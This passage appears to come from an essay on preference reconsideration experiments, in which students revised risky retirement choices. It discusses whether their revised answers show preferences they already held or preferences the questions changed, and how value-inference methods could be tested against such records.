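The comparison with agreeing pairs shows that students don't change their answers merely because they are asked about them. It can't rule out pressure to be consistent, since the agreeing pairs had no inconsistency to resolve. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules are a better check for that pressure.

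One kind of conflict did not decline. Some students chose differently at age 50 depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, in 13.9 per cent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that these students may really care about what they gave up. They tried a model in which a person who has turned down a safe income becomes bolder afterwards, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

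The revisions barely changed how much risk the students took overall. When one option was clearly riskier, students chose it about a third of a percentage point more often with each stage of reconsideration. In a fuller statistical model, risk aversion showed no systematic change, but random variation in the answers fell by 70 per cent. Reconsideration mostly made the students' answers more consistent, and their first answers would have given about as good an estimate of their average risk aversion as their revised ones.

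### What a revised choice is evidence of

Some revisions are easy to interpret. If a student misreads a pie chart and later corrects her answer, she wanted the same retirement all along, just as Fred wanted the diamond when he asked for the wrong box. Her second answer is better evidence of what she already valued.

Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had changed their answers. In 45.7 per cent of cases, the student said her first choice was a mistake. In another 38.4 per cent, she picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." The experimenters take this second reason as a sign that she had come to understand her preference better, although it literally says that the questions changed her preference.

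A value-inference method that had inferred her final answer from her first ones would have been right about what she valued at the start if she discovered what she already wanted, but wrong if the questions changed her, even though its answer matched her final one. Her answers don't show which happened, and she may not know herself.

When students left their answers in conflict, 56.8 per cent of the time they said the two situations were different enough to justify different choices, and 24.9 per cent of the time they said some of the options were equally good. An experimenter who is sure of the axiom can treat students who gave the first reason as needing another explanation, but if she isn't sure, she can accept that they understood the question and disagree with her.

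The experimenter's own view also determines which choices people get to reconsider. Benjamin and colleagues' program looks for choices that conflict with expected utility theory. A 20-year-old who recklessly takes the riskiest investment on every screen never violates the theory, so the program never prompts her to reconsider. Another experimenter might ask her to spend an hour with a pensioner who lives on the lowest of the possible incomes. She might then change every answer, and her new answers would be as consistent as the old ones.

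*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the two main approaches in this research as involving "some sort of 'education' or 'preaching'". An hour with a pensioner would also be a kind of education. To decide whether it would inform the student or frighten her, the experimenter must already have a view of what good reflection is. The student can respond only to what the experimenter shows her, like the judges who saw only Alice's path on a grid.

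Experimenters could learn more by randomly assigning people to different prompts. One group might read arguments for the axioms, another might read arguments against them, and a third might talk to pensioners. If all three groups ended up making similar choices, it would matter less which prompt was the right one. This would be a rougher test than running copies of an artificial agent, because the experimenter could only compare groups, not see how the same person would respond to each prompt.

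Records of this kind can still be used to test predictions. Researchers could give a method a student's first answers, have it predict what she will choose after a stated series of prompts, and score the prediction against her actual choice. This would be the human equivalent of predicting the painters' adviser's weight after two arguments in a stated order. A method that did badly on this test would deserve little trust about longer reflection.

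The score would have to allow for how much people's answers vary between sessions. Among students who faced the same amounts of money in both sessions, final answers matched 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the answers they gave before reconsidering. This suggests that reconsidering moved students towards fairly stable answers. Even so, a method that learned students' final answers perfectly in the first session and repeated them would have been wrong about more than one in five of their final answers in the second, a few weeks later.
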